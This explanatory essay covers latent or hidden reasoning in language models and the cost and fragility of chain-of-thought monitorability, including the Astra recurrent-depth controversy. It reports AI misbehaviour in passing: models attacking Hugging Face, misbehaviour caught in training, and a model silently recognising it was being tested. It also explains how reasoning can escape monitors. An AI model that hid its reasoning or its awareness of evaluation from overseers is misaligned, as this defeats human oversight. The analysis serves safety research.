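Every written token requires another pass through the model. At a hundredth of a second per token, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take 100 seconds. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that reasoning can run to tens of thousands of tokens and that the delay grows in proportion to the length. Some of the work grows faster than that. In a standard model, each new token is compared with all the earlier ones, so 10,000 tokens require about 50 million comparisons and 20,000 require about 200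 million.

Writing a token also discards information. Before choosing each token, the model computes a hidden state, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits. A list of 4,000 16-bit numbers can hold 64,000 bits, although a model wouldn't use all of that space for reasoning.

A method called Coconut lets a model reason without writing out its steps. As *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains, the model feeds its hidden state back in as the next input instead of selecting a word. Training gradually replaces the written steps with hidden ones. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes a second method, CODI, which trains the hidden steps to match the effect of written ones. It also describes hybrids that alternate between hidden steps and text so that people can read part of the reasoning.

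Existing methods of this kind typically use only about ten hidden steps, which would take a tenth of a second at the same speed per step. But ten hidden steps may not be able to replace 10,000 tokens on a hard problem. It is also unclear where any benefit comes from. *The Weight of Silence* argues that a chess model's trained weights matter more than the hidden steps it takes while running.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why today's models write out their working. Most use a design called the transformer, in which information passes through a fixed number of layers for each token. A model with 100 layers can do at most 100 steps in sequence before it writes something. With 1,000 tokens it can do up to 100,000, but only by passing intermediate results through the text. So on hard enough problems, some of the working has to appear in the text,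 and people can usually understand it because models learn to write from human language.

The authors, from several leading AI companies and research groups, warn that this readability may not last. A model that reasons in hidden states may not need to write its steps down, and training that penalises long reasoning could make a model leave out important steps. They ask developers to measure readability, publish the results, and consider them when choosing a design. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning becomes harder to follow during training.

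OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) examined this cost. The researchers trained a family of models, using about 100 times as much computing for the largest as for the smallest. They ran each model with different amounts of reasoning and measured how well another model could predict its behaviour from what it wrote. At similar levels of ability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could be easier to follow than a larger model that reasoned briefly. The smaller model needed more computing in total, and OpenAI calls this extra computing a "monitorability tax".

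Suppose a model with 100 billion weights answers a question after 1,000 tokens, and one with 10 billion weights needs 20,000 tokens to do as well. Computing per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so the smaller model uses a tenth as much per token but, because it writes 20 times as many tokens, twice as much in total. It might also take longer, which OpenAI left out of its comparison. OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences between models could be due to chance.

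The developer pays this tax on every answer, whereas a bigger computer for ACAS Xu is bought once per aircraft. If readable reasoning added a tenth of a cent to each answer, a service that gave a billion answers a day would pay an extra $1 million a day. High use gives developers a continuing reason to cut the readable reasoning, even though no hard limit forces them to.

### What developers did in 2026

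By January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI developers, had acknowledged the problem. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) warned that "technical and commercial pressures" could end people's ability to read models' reasoning, and recommended making readability a key measure in development and release decisions.

OpenAI has taken some of the steps that Korbak and colleagues proposed. It publishes readability scores in its model reports and has added them to the reports for several older models. It has also released test data and code so that other developers can measure their own models. Publishing the scores reveals a loss of readability, but it doesn't oblige a developer to pay to prevent one.

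In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique used to improve OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model would also make the model reveal less of its thinking. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, identifies the technique as recurrent depth, in which a model passes information through some of its layers more than once before writing the next token. Kahn reports that this can reduce the computing needed for each prompt, while many businesses are complaining about the price of advanced models.

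Suppose a model has 50 layers and runs 20 of them twice. It does the work of 70 layers for each token but stores the weights of only 50. Each token takes 40% more computing, so running layers twice saves computing only if the model writes at least 29% fewer tokens for the same result. Fewer tokens would also leave people with less to read. A larger ordinary model can have a similar effect because it also does more work before each token.

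OpenAI disputed the report, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a 2023 model. Hashim notes in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026) that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence, and takes the figure to mean that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. The figure implies a limit on how much Astra can compute before it writes each token, but it doesn't show how much less Astra writes than it otherwise would.

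Several critics told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about the example it set. If one company lowers its costs this way, its competitors have a reason to follow and go further, because a developer that keeps paying for readable reasoning may lose customers to one that doesn't. Pachocki also expects models' reasoning to become harder to monitor for reasons unrelated to their architecture, but has said that OpenAI is working to strengthen monitoring.

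Developers also lose out when reasoning becomes unreadable, which gives them their own reason to keep some of it as text. Kahn reports that written reasoning was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct how OpenAI models came to attack the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Hashim adds that reading it had earlier helped OpenAI catch misbehaviour during training. Unreadable reasoning also damages developers' reputations. Within days of the first report, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to document such changes.

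Customers often see less of a model's reasoning than its developers do. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the main services in May 2026. OpenAI gave customers summaries of the reasoning and a token count, but not the original text. Anthropic could return text or a summary, although some of its models left the reasoning out by default. Google displayed its models' reasoning in one of its developer tools. These choices affect who can read the reasoning but don't change whether the model writes it. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on showing reasoning to users, because a developer worried about its reputation might then train the reasoning to look good, which could make it less informative.

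Developers may also be able to train models to write more informative reasoning, as *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues. They could then regain some readability without paying for longer reasoning on every answer.

### Where the comparison with tables fails

Engineers can read the numbers that decide the advisory directly from the ACAS Xu table. A language model's written reasoning doesn't show everything that decides its output, because only some of the computation passes through the text. The rest takes place in hidden states, and Korbak and colleagues describe the text as an incomplete record. In experiments reported in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models wrote up to three times a stated word limit even though their reasoning was mainly about staying within it.

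A model's written reasoning also covers only one answer at a time, so readers learn little from it about how the model will answer the next question. The drone's four-row table, by contrast, shows what the drone will do in every state the table covers. Written reasoning can make an answer partly interpretable, but it doesn't make the model inspectable, because nobody can list all the questions and check the answers.

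When engineers replace a table with a neural network, they can count the network's errors against the table. A developer that replaces the written steps in a chain of thought with hidden ones can still check whether the answers are right, but it has no correct steps to check every hidden step against.

Researchers are trying to read the hidden states directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. If the rebuilt state is close to the original, the description must have kept much of the information. Using this method on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

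If such tools become reliable, hidden reasoning would be less opaque, but reading it would still cost money. Both added models start as copies of the model under study, so describing a hidden state means running another model of about the same size. Training rewards rebuilding the hidden state accurately but does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.
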